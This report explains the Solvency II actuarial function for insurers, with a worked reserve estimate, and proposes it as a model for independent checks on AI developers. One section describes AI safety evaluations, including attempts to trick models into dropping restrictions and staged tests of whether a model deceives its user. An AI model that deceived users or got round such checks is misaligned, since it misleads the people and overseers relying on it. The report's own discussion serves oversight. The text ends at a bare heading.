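# The Solvency II actuarial function as an independent technical check, and as a model for AI developers

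## Insurance reserves, control functions and AI evaluations

Solvency II, the European Union's regulatory framework for insurance companies, requires each insurer to have an office called the actuarial function. Its staff check the insurer's estimate of what it owes policyholders, give opinions on which risks the insurer accepts and how it protects itself against large losses, and report in writing to the board. The office is named after actuaries, who use statistics and financial mathematics to value uncertain future payments. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on uncertain technical estimates of what a new model can do and how safely it behaves, and they mostly produce those estimates themselves. Whether the law should require them to set up a similar office depends partly on how well the actuarial function works for insurers.

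### Why an insurer's largest liability is an estimate

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, so it owes money for events whose cost nobody yet knows: a car accident that the victim has not reported, a lawsuit that will take six years, an illness that appears long after the policy has ended. It must still put a figure for these costs on its balance sheet, and the money it sets aside for them is commonly called reserves. The American Academy of Actuaries wrote *An Overview for P/C Insurers' Audit Committees* (2020) for directors of US property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, buildings and legal liability. It says reserves are typically the largest liability by a wide margin and the greatest source of uncertainty in the accounts. Most companies know what they owe their creditors, but an insurer's debt depends on future settlement talks and jury verdicts. Life insurers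 have the same difficulty over longer periods, because the cost of a pension that starts today depends on how long the pensioner lives.

An error in this figure can last for years. When claims take a decade to settle, the insurer has paid only a small part of them in the first year or two, and the estimate depends largely on the assumption that new claims will turn out like old ones. The American Academy of Actuaries lists the usual reasons insurers later announce large increases in reserves, including fast growth, entry into a type of business where the company has no experience, court rulings, unexpected rises in medical costs, and mass litigation such as that over opioids. Past claims data give little warning of any of these. Growth also hides the problem, because premiums on new policies arrive long before the claims, so a company with inadequate reserves can keep paying its bills on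 time. The error also affects prices, since an insurer that underestimates the cost of its old policies will charge too little for new ones.

An insurer's managers might prefer a low figure for its reserves. Suppose the insurer has assets of €600 million and reserves of €500 million, which leaves €100 million of its own money as a cushion. If the claims will really cost €550 million, the reserves are short by only a tenth of their stated amount, but the true cushion is €50 million, half the reported figure. Every euro that managers take off the reserves adds a euro to this year's profit before tax. Higher profit supports bonuses, dividends and the share price, and a larger reported cushion makes the regulator less likely to intervene. The managers who chose the figure may have left by the time the claims come in.

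Insurers can also be tempted to set reserves too high. High reserves lower this year's taxable profit, and managers can release the surplus in a bad year to make results look steady. KeAi's *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025), a publisher's notice of research led by Pingyi Lou of Fudan University, explains that the reward for adjusting reserves differs between lines of business because tax and capital rules treat the lines differently. A reviewer therefore has to check whether reserves are too high or too low, both in each line and in total.

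Actuaries usually lead the work of estimating reserves, with help from claims staff, lawyers and the people who sell the policies. In the US system that the American Academy of Actuaries describes, however, management decides which figure to book and may depart from the actuary's. Management can do so honestly, because competent actuaries can reach different answers from the same data and often give a range of reasonable estimates instead of a single number. A figure near the bottom of the range is hard to fault in any one year, so the Academy suggests that directors ask how management's position within the range has moved over time and whether past estimates have tended to err in the same direction.

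### Technical provisions, capital, underwriting and reinsurance

Solvency II is based on *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which calls reserves "technical provisions". Article 77 defines these as the sum of a best estimate and a risk margin, according to *Calculation of technical provisions* in the online rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national regulators.

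The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of all future payments on existing policies, minus the money still due to come in on them, discounted to today. It equals the sum over all years of E(CFₜ) / (1 + rₜ)ᵗ, where E(CFₜ) is the expected net payment in year t and rₜ is the risk-free interest rate for that year. In an invented example, an insurer facing a single lawsuit estimates a 50% chance of paying nothing, a 30% chance of paying €1 million and a 20% chance of paying €4 million, in each case three years from now. The average is €1.1 million, which is worth about €1.04 million today at an interest rate of 2%.

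The risk margin raises the total to what another insurer would expect to receive for taking over the obligations. That insurer would have to hold capital in case of a bad outcome, and its investors would want a return on it. If the lawsuit required €500,000 of capital for each of the three years, and investors wanted 5% a year above the risk-free rate, the margin would come to about €70,000. The technical provisions for the case would then be about €1.11 million.

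The insurer in this example will pay nothing, €1 million or €4 million, but never the estimated €1.1 million. The outcome of one case therefore cannot show whether the estimate was good. That requires comparing estimates with experience over many claims and several years.

The Solvency Capital Requirement comes on top of the technical provisions. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* defines it as the own funds (broadly, assets minus liabilities) that an insurer needs to absorb its losses over one year with 99.5% confidence, or in all but the worst year in 200. For existing policies, this capital covers only unexpected losses, because expected losses belong in the best estimate. If the best estimate is too low, the insurer has overstated its own funds, and some of the capital meant for unexpected losses will go on ordinary claims.

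Underwriting and reinsurance determine how large and how uncertain these liabilities become. Underwriting is choosing which risks to accept and at what price, and an insurer's rules for this are its underwriting policy. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys for itself. For example, a home insurer might pay another company to cover losses above €50 million from a single storm. Reinsurance brings its own uncertainty, since the reinsurer may dispute the bill or be unable to pay it. Under Article 77, insurers must calculate the best estimate without deducting what they expect to recover from reinsurers, and value those recoveries separately.

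### The board, the supervisor and the four key functions

Solvency II gives ultimate responsibility for an insurer's compliance to its "administrative, management or supervisory body". This term covers the different structures allowed by member states' company law, under which some companies have one board and others two. This report uses "board" for all of them. The supervisor, the national authority that oversees insurers, can require an insurer to improve its governance. The insurer must tell the supervisor who is responsible for the main control posts, and must notify it when someone has been replaced because they no longer met the standards of competence and integrity.

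Those posts belong to four key functions:

| Key function | Main work |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Helps the company identify, measure and manage its risks; designs and tests the insurer's own capital model, if it has one |
| Compliance | Advises the board on the law and on the effect of legal changes |
| Internal audit | Evaluates whether internal controls and the rest of the governance system work |
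| Actuarial | Coordinates and checks the calculation of technical provisions; gives opinions on underwriting and reinsurance |

BaFin's *Governance* (2024), a guidance page from the German supervisor, says all four functions are meant to provide adequate and independent control within the company. BaFin lets insurers organise the functions largely as they like, in proportion to their size and risks, provided that nobody can influence the functions in a way that stops them from working objectively.

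Companies in many industries describe arrangements of this kind with the three lines model, formerly called the three lines of defence. In the version set out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), the people who run the business form the first line and manage the risks their own work creates. Specialists in the second line advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board a view independent of management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body behind the best-known version, revised the model in 2020 and, according to its *Statements of Position*, again on 8 July 2026. The outline has stayed the same. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary of the new text by the advisory firm CRI, describes the second line as offering both expertise and challenge "in support of management".

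The actuarial function usually counts as second line, which suits it because it both helps to produce the technical provisions and tells the board whether they are reliable. Critics whom Schuett cites say that second-line staff can be too close to the people who seek profit, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. The evidence does not settle how much this matters. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organisation followed the three lines model, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and the few relevant studies concern only internal audit.

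### From the appointed actuary to the actuarial function

Several countries had a statutory actuary long before the EU did. *The Regulatory Role of the Actuary* (Daykin, 1999) traces the role of actuaries in British regulation back to 1819. The closest forerunner of today's function was the appointed actuary. Section 15 of the *Insurance Companies Act 1974* required a company to appoint an actuary within one month of starting long-term business, chiefly life insurance, and to give the government the actuary's name and qualifications within 14 days of the appointment. The company also had to report the end of an appointment within 14 days, so it could not quietly dismiss an actuary it found inconvenient.

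The Act said little about what the actuary should do, so the profession issued a guide in May 1975. In a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1977), the trade minister Clinton Davis commended the guide to the directors of every life insurer and stressed that the actuary needed access to information at all times. Other countries, including Ireland, adopted versions of the post. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland's practice standard, *GN1(ROI): Actuaries and Long-Term Insurance Business* (1997), covered appointed actuaries and also actuaries who served life insurers as directors or senior employees.

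Britain abolished the role of appointed actuary in December 2004. Earlier that year, an inquiry into the troubled life insurer Equitable Life had prompted the government to order a review of the profession. The resulting *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (HM Treasury, 2005) says that reserving a post for actuaries ensures that the company takes qualified advice, gives the regulator an individual against whom it can enforce standards, and creates "a counter balance to management". The review also warns that a reserved post encourages people to rely too heavily on the actuary's advice, and many users of that advice admitted that they neither scrutinised it nor had anyone else review it. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, divided the old job. An actuarial function holder now advised a life insurer's management, a separate role dealt with policies that share in the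 insurer's profits, and a reviewing actuary from outside the company advised its auditor on the liabilities. Insurers of cars, buildings and liability still had no reserved post.

*The roles of actuaries in UK life offices* (O'Brien, Gallagher, Green and colleagues, 2015) combined an analysis of senior posts with a survey and interviews. It found that, shortly before Solvency II took effect, only a small number of actuarial function holders sat on the boards they advised. Fewer executive directors of life insurers were actuaries than in 1990, although more non-executive directors were.

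The 2009 Directive, which applied from 2016, extended the requirement to non-life insurers across the EU and assigned the duty to a function, which may be a whole team, instead of to one named officer. *Application of the Solvency II Actuarial Function to general insurance firms* (2016), a paper in the *British Actuarial Journal*, treats the formal function as a new idea and stresses that its opinions on underwriting and reinsurance are not "sign offs". The function gives its view, and others make the decision. Amendments to Solvency II take effect on 30 January 2027.

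### Capability and safety evaluations of AI models

Developers of large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cannot tell from a model's training exactly what it will be able to do, so they test it. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including whether it can do something dangerous. Testers might ask it questions that a trained virologist would find hard, or measure how far it can break into a simulated company network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails at a task in one attempt may succeed with better instructions, software tools and a hundred attempts, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

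A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Testers may send the model thousands of harmful requests and count the refusals, try to trick it into dropping its restrictions, or stage a situation in which it could apparently deceive its user without being caught. They can only sample the situations the model will meet once millions of people use it, so their results are estimates too.

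Several leading developers have published policies that tie such results to decisions about release. A typical policy describes a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model with that ability. Staff run the evaluations, judge whether the model has reached the dangerous level and report their conclusion to the executives who decide. If they conclude that it has, the company can face delay and expense; otherwise it can release the model with ordinary safeguards. Outside testers sometimes take part, but the company that wants to release the model generally also chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities and interprets the scores. When Schuett looked at public information in 2022, neither the big technology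 companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the three lines model, although the big companies did seem to have internal audit. It is therefore unclear who, apart from the staff who reached the conclusion, checks it before the company acts on it.

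## The legal duty to check reserves and data

Article 48 of the Directive, the subject of EIOPA's *Actuarial function*, gives the actuarial function six tasks concerning technical provisions. It must coordinate their calculation, ensure that the methods, models and assumptions are appropriate, and assess whether the data are sufficient and of good quality. It must also compare best estimates with experience and tell the board how reliable and adequate the calculation is. When the insurer has too little good data for a reliable statistical method, the function oversees the alternative method the insurer uses.

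Two further sets of rules supply the detail. The first is Delegated Regulation 2015/35, which the European Commission adopted under the Directive and which binds insurers directly. Its Article 272, *Actuarial function*, breaks the six tasks into specific pieces of work. The second is EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance* (2015), where Guidelines 47 to 49 cover coordination, data quality and testing against experience. The guidelines do not legally bind insurers. Each national supervisor had two months to tell EIOPA whether it would comply, and to give reasons if it would not. A supervisor that agreed to comply must ensure that its insurers do too. EIOPA also published an explanatory text, which is not subject to comply-or-explain but which supervisors may follow in their daily work.

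Some of these rules are about to change. According to *Solvency II Delegated Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, the amendments due in January 2027 extend to the Delegated Regulation. In April, EIOPA (2026) also proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including the set on governance. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Consultation Summary Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (2026) reports that about 83 of 294 guidelines would be deleted. EIOPA argues that these guidelines repeat the revised framework or describe what insurers already do. The association, which represents 38 national bodies of actuaries, replied that insurers may behave consistently because the guidelines exist, a claim that is hard to test before they are deleted.

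### Coordinating the calculation

Many people contribute to an insurer's best estimate. Claims handlers record payments, actuaries in different departments model different products, and IT staff run the systems that hold the policies. Coordination means making their work fit together and checking that the result follows the valuation rules. EIOPA's explanatory text treats testing methods, assumptions and data as part of coordination. It lets each insurer decide who does the calculations, provided that someone validates them independently.

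Article 272 requires the function to ensure that the insurer sorts its obligations into homogeneous risk groups, meaning groups of policies whose claims behave alike. Suppose a car insurer settles windscreen claims within weeks and injury claims over several years. An average payment pattern for the two together will be wrong once the insurer starts selling a larger share of one kind of cover. But if the insurer splits the business too finely, a group may have only a dozen claims a year, too few claims to show a reliable pattern. According to the explanatory text, the groups should be detailed enough to show the trends in each driver of risk and still leave enough data for statistical analysis.

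The function must also ensure that the insurer properly assesses the options and guarantees in its contracts. For example, a life insurance policy may let the customer cash it in early for a guaranteed sum. This costs the insurer little in most years but a great deal when many customers do it at once, so an estimate based on ordinary years would be too low. The assessment must also use market prices and generally available data on insured risks, which makes it harder for an insurer to argue from its own experience alone.

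Under Article 272(2), the methods and assumptions must suit both the line of business and the way the insurer manages it. A method can therefore become unsuitable even if the policies stay the same, for example after the claims department reorganises. Article 272(3) also requires the actuarial function to check that the IT systems adequately support the actuarial and statistical procedures. A system that stores only the total paid on each claim, without the dates, could not support the method in the worked example below.

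According to the explanatory text, the function should examine each assumption in proportion to how much a change in it would move the best estimate, and how much that movement matters to the insurer.

Each year the function must also compare the technical provisions with last year's and justify any material difference. Under Guideline 47, this includes explaining the effect of each material change in data, methods or assumptions. If reserves have fallen by €10 million, the board needs to know whether the insurer paid off old claims or adopted a more optimistic assumption. Managers could improve a poor year's result by adjusting several assumptions slightly, and each adjustment might look defensible on its own. A table listing the effect of every change would show the board that all the adjustments lowered reserves.

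### What counts as complete, accurate and appropriate data

Statistical methods project past claims into the future, so a fault in the records carries over into the estimate. Article 82 of the Directive requires data that are complete, accurate and appropriate. EIOPA's *Data used in the calculation of technical provisions* is about Article 19 of the Delegated Regulation, which defines these three terms.

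Data are complete if they contain enough history to assess the risks and identify trends in them, cover every homogeneous risk group, and leave out nothing relevant without justification. An insurer that dropped an unusually bad year from its records, for example, would have to justify the omission.

Accurate data contain no material errors, are consistent across the periods used for one estimate, and are recorded promptly and uniformly. Data can be inconsistent even if every entry is correct. For example, if the claims department began in 2024 to count lawyers' fees as part of the cost of a claim, the payments for 2023 and 2024 would not be comparable.

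Appropriateness is the broadest of the requirements. The data must suit their purpose, fit the assumptions behind the statistical method and reflect the risks the insurer has actually taken on. Ten years of faultless records about rural drivers would not be appropriate for an insurer that has since moved into insuring city taxis. The insurer must also have enough data of the right kind to keep material errors out of the estimate. An error is material if it could influence the decisions or judgement of anyone who uses the result, including the supervisor. Article 19 sets no percentage threshold. An error of €1 million may therefore be material at an insurer that barely meets its capital requirement, but not at one of the same size with plenty of spare capital.

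An insurer may use outside data, such as market-wide claims statistics, under stricter conditions. It must know where the data come from and how they were processed, identify trends in them, and show that they suit its portfolio better than internal data alone. Guideline 48 requires the actuarial function to assess internal and external data against these standards and, where relevant, to recommend better procedures.

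The reviewer can check the reserves and data only if the insurer has kept records. Article 265, the subject of EIOPA's *Valuation of technical provisions*, requires the insurer to document how it collected the data and analysed their quality, chose its assumptions and methods, and validated the result.

National versions of Article 82 differ in what they make the insurer responsible for. In Ireland, according to Better Regulation's *Regulation 95 Data quality and application of approximations*, an insurer must have internal processes and procedures to ensure good data. The British rule, in the PRA Rulebook's *Data Quality and Application of Approximations*, requires firms to ensure that the data are appropriate, complete and accurate. On a literal reading, an insurer with sound procedures but a faulty data set could comply with the Irish rule but not the British one.

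Insurers sometimes lack good data. An insurer that has just started to cover surgeons may have four open lawsuits and no claims history to project from. Article 82 then allows approximations, including a separate estimate for each case. Article 48 requires the actuarial function to oversee the calculation in such cases. The function must ensure that the insurer uses the most appropriate approximation and, according to EIOPA's explanatory text, must give reasons for the assumptions in any case-by-case estimate. These estimates depend heavily on judgement, and there is little experience to test them against.

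### A worked estimate

An invented insurer sells one kind of liability cover and pays all claims in full by the end of the third year, counting the year of the accident as the first. It is now the end of 2025. The table gives cumulative payments in millions of euros, with estimates in italics. The example leaves out discounting, expenses, reinsurance and future accidents.

| Year of accident | Paid after 1 year | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 3 years | Still to pay |
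|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 90 | 99 | 0 |
| 2024 | 64 | 96 | *105.6* | *9.6* |
| 2025 | 70 | *105.0* | *115.5* | *45.5* |

The insurer's staff estimate the missing figures by assuming that newer claims will grow as older ones did. Between the first and second years, payments on the 2023 and 2024 claims rose from 124 to 186 in total, which gives a second-year growth factor of 1.5. Between the second and third years, payments on the 2023 claims rose from 90 to 99, which gives a third-year growth factor of 1.1. Actuaries call this the chain-ladder method. The amount outstanding is

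96 × (1.1 − 1) + 70 × (1.5 × 1.1 − 1) = 9.6 + 45.5 = 55.1.

The reviewer first checks the data by comparing the claims records with the insurer's bank statements, and finds that the records for 2025 omit payments of 2. The true first-year figure for the 2025 claims is therefore 72, and their expected total cost rises by 3.3, from 115.5 to 118.8. The insurer has already paid the missing 2, so the amount outstanding rises by 1.3.

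A payment with the wrong date can have the opposite effect. Suppose instead that the 2025 records were right, but staff had entered first-year payments totalling 2 on the 2023 claims a year late. Correcting the date would raise the starting figure for 2023 from 60 to 62, lower the second-year factor to about 1.48 and reduce the amount outstanding by 1.8. The reviewer therefore cannot assume that correcting an error will make the estimate more cautious.

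The reviewer then tests the assumptions. Raising the second-year factor from 1.5 to 1.6 would increase the original estimate by 7.7, to 62.8. The factor of 1.5 looks solid because payments grew by exactly that much for both the 2023 and the 2024 claims, but two years is a small sample. The third-year factor of 1.1 has even less support, since only the 2023 claims have reached their third year. Raising it to 1.15 would add about 10 to the estimate. Because a smaller change in this factor would change the estimate more, the reviewer should start the discussion of uncertainty there. They might also look for market data on how similar claims develop in their third year.

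Tests of this kind make up the sensitivity analysis required by Article 272(5), which must cover each major risk behind the obligations. Changing one assumption at a time can miss how errors combine. If the true factors were 1.6 and 1.15, the insurer would owe 73.2, about a third more than it had estimated. The analysis shows that a factor of 1.6 would cost 7.7, but not how likely that factor is. Article 272 therefore also requires the function to tell the board the sources and degree of uncertainty. With three years of data, the reviewer can support only a rough judgement of that uncertainty.

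### When payments differ from the estimate

A year later the insurer can compare the estimate with actual payments. It expected to pay 44.6 in 2026 on accidents up to the end of 2025. This consisted of the last 9.6 on the 2024 claims and 35.0 on the 2025 claims, raising the total paid on those from 70 to 105. It paid 54.0, which was 9.4 (21%) more than expected.

Article 272(4) requires the function to use such comparisons to review past best estimates and improve the current ones. Under Guideline 49, the function must report material deviations to the board, investigate their causes and, where applicable, propose changes to the assumptions or the model. The guideline rightly puts the investigation before the remedy, because the same excess can call for opposite remedies depending on its cause.

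One possible cause is claims inflation, a rise in the cost of the same repair or injury. If every payment in 2026 cost 21% more than expected, the insurer would have paid 11.6 on the 2024 claims and 42.4 on the 2025 claims. It should then expect the remaining payments on the 2025 claims, due in 2027, to total 12.7 instead of 10.5, even if prices rise no further.

The insurer may instead have settled claims faster. Suppose the claims department hired more staff in 2026 and paid many claims that it would otherwise have paid in 2027. The total cost of the 2025 claims is still 115.5, but the insurer has paid 114.4 and has only 1.1 left to pay.

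| € million | Expected | Claims inflation | Faster settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2026 on 2024 claims | 9.6 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Paid in 2026 on 2025 claims | 35.0 | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| Left to pay on 2025 claims | 10.5 | 12.7 | 1.1 |

The insurer should raise the remaining estimate if the cause is claims inflation, but cut it by nine tenths if the cause is faster settlement. Staff who reran the model unchanged after a speed-up would apply the old third-year factor of 1.1 to payments of 114.4 and set aside 11.4, ten times the amount needed. They would make a similar mistake with 2026 accidents, because a second-year factor of 1.5 is too high if the department now pays more in the first year.

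The total of 54.0 fits either explanation, so the reviewer needs other evidence. 2026 was the last payment year for the 2024 claims, so there were no later payments to bring forward. If those claims cost more than 9.6, faster settlement cannot be the reason. The number of payments also helps. Suppose the insurer had expected 4,460 payments averaging €10,000. Claims inflation would have led to about 4,460 payments averaging €12,100, while faster settlement would have led to 5,400 averaging €10,000. The reviewer would also ask the claims manager whether anything had changed, which is one way to apply the rule that methods must suit how the business is managed.

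In practice, both causes may operate in the same year, and the excess may also come from a few very large claims that are no guide to future claims. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Standard of Actuarial Practice 2 (ESAP2)* (2021), a model standard for the function's report, suggests separating deviations due to chance from those that cast doubt on the data, methods or assumptions, and says the report should disclose any material judgement behind the distinction. This matters because chance is a convenient explanation for managers who would prefer not to change the estimate.

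If faster settlement explains the whole excess, the old claims will cost what the insurer had expected, and its profit will not change. If claims inflation is the cause, they will cost 11.6 more, made up of the 9.4 already paid above the estimate and another 2.2 in 2027. Managers who would rather not report that loss have a reason to favour faster settlement as the explanation, and the reviewer should not accept it without the payment counts.

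Suppose the counts point to claims inflation. The reviewer would write to the board that payments in 2026 exceeded the estimate by 9.4, that the number of payments was as expected, and that their average size had risen by about a fifth. The reviewer would recommend raising the remaining estimate for the 2025 claims from 10.5 to 12.7 and adding an explicit inflation assumption to the model. The reviewer would also warn that 12.7 allows for no further price rise and that another 5% in 2027 would cost about 0.6 more, and might add that premiums for new policies may now be too low, a matter for the function's separate opinion on underwriting.

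If the counts suggested faster settlement, the reviewer would recommend cutting the remaining estimate to 1.1 and replacing the old growth factors. They would probably say that the new payment pattern was still uncertain after one year. They could also recommend that the claims department warn the actuaries before it next changes its practice.

### The report to the board

The function must submit a written report to the board at least once a year. Under Article 272(8), the report documents all the function's tasks and their results, clearly identifies any deficiencies and recommends how to remedy them. Information given to the board on technical provisions must include a reasoned analysis of whether the calculation is reliable and adequate, and the uncertainty and sensitivity findings. The function must state and explain any concerns it has about the adequacy of the reserves. EIOPA's explanatory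 text adds that if the accuracy of the data is materially uncertain, the report needs to describe the uncertainty and explain how the calculation dealt with it.

The Delegated Regulation leaves the form of the report open, and ESAP2 specifies much of it. ESAP2 distinguishes what a report must contain from what it should contain. An actuary may depart from a "should" if following it would mislead, as long as the actuary discloses the departure and the reason for it.

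| Subject | The report must | The report should |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Give a clear view on the adequacy and reliability of the technical provisions | Give the opening and closing amounts and explain how the main movements affected own funds |
| Data | Describe the controls on the data and identify material limitations | Disclose concerns about how the insurer documented the data |
| Methods | Explain how the function assessed whether they were appropriate | Point out unusual methods, and material differences between the results of different models |
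| Assumptions | Explain how the function assessed the data and methods behind them | Disclose the key assumptions and any material changes since the last report |
| Experience | Draw attention to concerns about the comparison process | Disclose what the review of past estimates found |
| Authors | Name the people responsible for writing it | Disclose conflicts of interest and material reliance on other people's work |

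In the worked example, these rules would give the board information it couldn't get from the final figure alone. The report should disclose that the third-year factor depends on a single year of claims, which is a material limitation of the data. If another actuarial model gave 62 instead of 55.1, the report should also mention the difference and explain what allowance the insurer had made for it.

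*Application of the Solvency II Actuarial Function to general insurance firms* notes that an insurer can assemble the actuarial function's report from component reports completed at suitable points in the function's yearly cycle. ESAP2 also allows this. Separate reports let the board read the findings on reserves while it can still act on that year's figures, but the directors then have to connect papers that reach them months apart.

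ESAP2 also recommends that the function discuss its conclusions with management while finalising the report, and seek the board's feedback afterwards. During the discussion with management, managers can correct factual mistakes, but they can also press for milder wording before any director has seen the original. Neither Article 48 nor Article 272 requires the function to record what it changed.

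### Recommendations without a veto

Neither Article 48 nor Article 272 gives the actuarial function the power to block a figure. Suppose the reviewer recommends a second-year factor of 1.6, which would bring the estimate to 62.8, but the board keeps 1.5 and approves 55.1. The function must explain its concern in the report, but neither article allows it to stop the board, put its own number on the balance sheet or delay the accounts until the two sides agree.

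The word "ensure" seems to imply a stronger role. Article 48 requires the function to ensure that methods and assumptions are appropriate, and Article 272 uses the same verb for data limitations, approximations, risk groups and options. Someone who must ensure a result would normally need the authority to bring it about. The function may have that authority in practice where it runs the calculation itself or instructs those who do. But this authority comes from how the insurer has organised the work, and the board, which bears the ultimate responsibility, can overrule the function. Guideline 47 fits this narrower reading, since a function that finds a breach of the valuation rules has to "propose corrections as appropriate". ESAP2 also implies that a board may refuse, because it recommends recording whether the insurer accepted each recommendation.

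Technical provisions must comply with the Directive whatever the board decides. If the method behind 55.1 broke the valuation rules, the insurer would be in breach and the supervisor could intervene. Cases where 55.1 and 62.8 are both defensible are harder. A veto would then replace the board's judgement with the actuary's and leave no one at the insurer to review the actuary's choice. Without a veto, the function depends on directors who read the report and are willing to challenge management. Its written warning still has some force, because directors who have received it cannot later claim they did not know, and ESAP2 lists supervisors among the report's possible readers.

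The rules require little follow-up after a warning. Guideline 45 requires internal audit to tell the board how long each shortcoming should take to fix and what happened to its earlier recommendations, but the guidelines on the actuarial function contain no equivalent. ESAP2 recommends a summary of progress in the following year's report, but it binds actuaries only if their standard-setting body has made it binding or they claim to have followed it. If the board does nothing about a deficiency, Article 272 requires the function to report it again the next year, but the function does not have to mention that the board has already seen it.

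## The legal duty to give opinions on underwriting and reinsurance

Besides its work on reserves, Article 48 of the Directive requires the actuarial function to give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy and another on the adequacy of the reinsurance arrangements. These opinions matter because by the time a reviewer finds that reserves are too low, the insurer can no longer change the price of the policies that caused the shortfall. Underwriters normally decide which risks to accept and at what price, and a separate team often buys the reinsurance, so in both opinions the function comments on other people's work.

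Article 272 of the Delegated Regulation, in EIOPA's online rulebook, sets the minimum content of each opinion. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) changes several nearby governance articles but leaves Article 272 unchanged.

### Whether premiums will cover future claims

Article 272(6) requires a conclusion on whether the premiums an insurer will earn are enough to pay future claims and expenses. This can reveal a larger problem than a check of the reserves would. The insurer in the worked example expected its 2025 claims to cost €115.5 million. If it had charged €150 million for that cover and spent €30 million on expenses, it would have expected a profit of €4.5 million. Claims inflation of 21% in 2026 added only €9.6 million to the cost of the 2025 claims, because the insurer had already paid €70 million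 at the old prices. If the insurer sells the same cover again at the same premium, inflation will affect every payment, so the claims will cost €139.8 million and the insurer will lose €19.8 million.

The conclusion must take account of options and guarantees in the contracts. If the insurer has promised its customers the same price for three years, it will keep making that loss until the promise runs out. Article 272 doesn't specify how far ahead the function should look. *Application of the Solvency II Actuarial Function to general insurance firms*, by a working party of British actuaries, suggests that the opinion may need to cover both the next year's business and a business plan of three to five years.

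The opinion must also include conclusions on the effect of inflation, legal risk, sustainability risks and changes in the mix of business. For a home insurer, sustainability risks could include more frequent floods as the climate warms. The original version of Article 272 did not mention sustainability risks, and the British rule in the PRA Rulebook still does not. A British actuary would probably have to consider floods anyway, since they affect whether premiums are sufficient, but the EU rule makes it harder to leave the subject out of the report.

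The underwriting opinion must also cover the effect of bonus-malus systems, which lower the premium for customers who make no claims and raise it for those who do. After a mild winter with few accidents, many drivers earn a discount. The insurer's average premium falls the next year, even though there is no reason to expect another mild winter.

### When a portfolio attracts worse risks

The function must also reach a conclusion on anti-selection, the tendency of a portfolio to attract or keep higher-risk customers. Suppose an insurer charges all its customers €500. Half of them cost it €300 a year on average and the other half €700, so premiums exactly cover claims. A competitor then learns to tell the two groups apart and offers the low-cost customers a policy for €400. If half of the low-cost customers leave, the average cost of the insurer's remaining customers rises to €567. The insurer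 can raise its price to cover this, but that gives the remaining low-cost customers a stronger reason to leave.

No single contract in this example looks wrong. The insurer followed its own rules and charged every customer the approved price, and the loss comes from who chose to stay. This is one good reason for the opinion to cover the insurer's underwriting in general and not every policy, as EIOPA's explanatory text provides. The text ties the scope of the opinion to what the board needs to know when it reviews the underwriting policy. Reviewing every policy would also be impractical, since a large car insurer may sell a million contracts a year. An actuary who approved individual contracts would in effect become one of the underwriters.

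The function may still need to look at individual contracts as evidence. According to the working party, the method depends on the type of insurer:

- A large insurer of cars or homes usually sets prices with a statistical model and leaves its underwriters little discretion. The function can review the model, and should test for anti-selection if the model uses only a few facts about each customer.
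- An insurer of businesses may have a pricing model that its underwriters often depart from. The function then needs to compare the premiums they actually charged with those the model produced.
- If there is no pricing model at all, the function may have to examine a sample of contracts one by one.

ESAP2 requires an overall opinion on the underwriting policy. It also recommends that the report explain how the function reached that opinion and suggest changes that might reduce anti-selection. In the example above, the obvious change would be to collect the information the competitor uses and charge the two groups different prices.

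National supervisors have interpreted the duty differently. *Summary of papers on Actuarial Function Report (AFR) and Actuarial Function Holder* (Thomson and Franken, 2017) compares guidance from several countries. The Central Bank of Ireland wanted an opinion on material underwriting and pricing policies in every line of business, but left the review of underwriting controls to risk management or internal audit. The National Bank of Belgium asked for more, including an opinion on the pricing, reserving and reinsurance of each new product at launch, and an analysis of the limits on what underwriters may accept. A Belgian actuary could therefore object to a product's price before the first sale, rather than in an annual opinion that might reach the board after a year of sales.

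### What the reinsurance opinion must cover

Article 272(7) requires the opinion on reinsurance to include an analysis of the "adequacy" of four things: the insurer's risk profile and underwriting policy, its reinsurers given their credit standing, the cover it can expect under stress, and the calculation of the amounts it can recover. The first is oddly worded, because a risk profile cannot be adequate or inadequate. The working party sensibly takes it to mean that the reinsurance should match the risks the insurer runs.

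A mismatch can be hard to see from the size of the cover alone. For the home insurer whose reinsurer pays for losses above €50 million from a single storm, one storm causing €200 million in losses would cost the insurer €50 million. Three storms causing €40 million each would cost it €120 million, because none of them reaches the threshold. The working party recommends testing the cover against both a very large event and a series of events. ESAP2 adds that the function should consider, where relevant, whether the insurer could renew its cover after a loss, since reinsurance may be unavailable when the insurer has used up its existing cover.

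A reinsurer's credit standing matters because the insurer still owes its customers the full amount if the reinsurer fails to pay. ESAP2 recommends that the function assess this standing and consider whether the insurer needs its own credit assessment beyond published ratings. In Ireland, according to Thomson and Franken, the function must take account of the important elements of all known agreements and letters, not just the original reinsurance contract. This is useful because a side letter in which the insurer promised to compensate the reinsurer for its losses could cancel the protection the contract appears to give.

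For insurance groups, EIOPA's Guideline 46 also calls for an opinion on the reinsurance policy and programme of the group as a whole. If one company in a group buys its reinsurance from another, the buyer's cover may look ample even though the group has passed no risk to an outside reinsurer.

### A cap on the reinsurer's share

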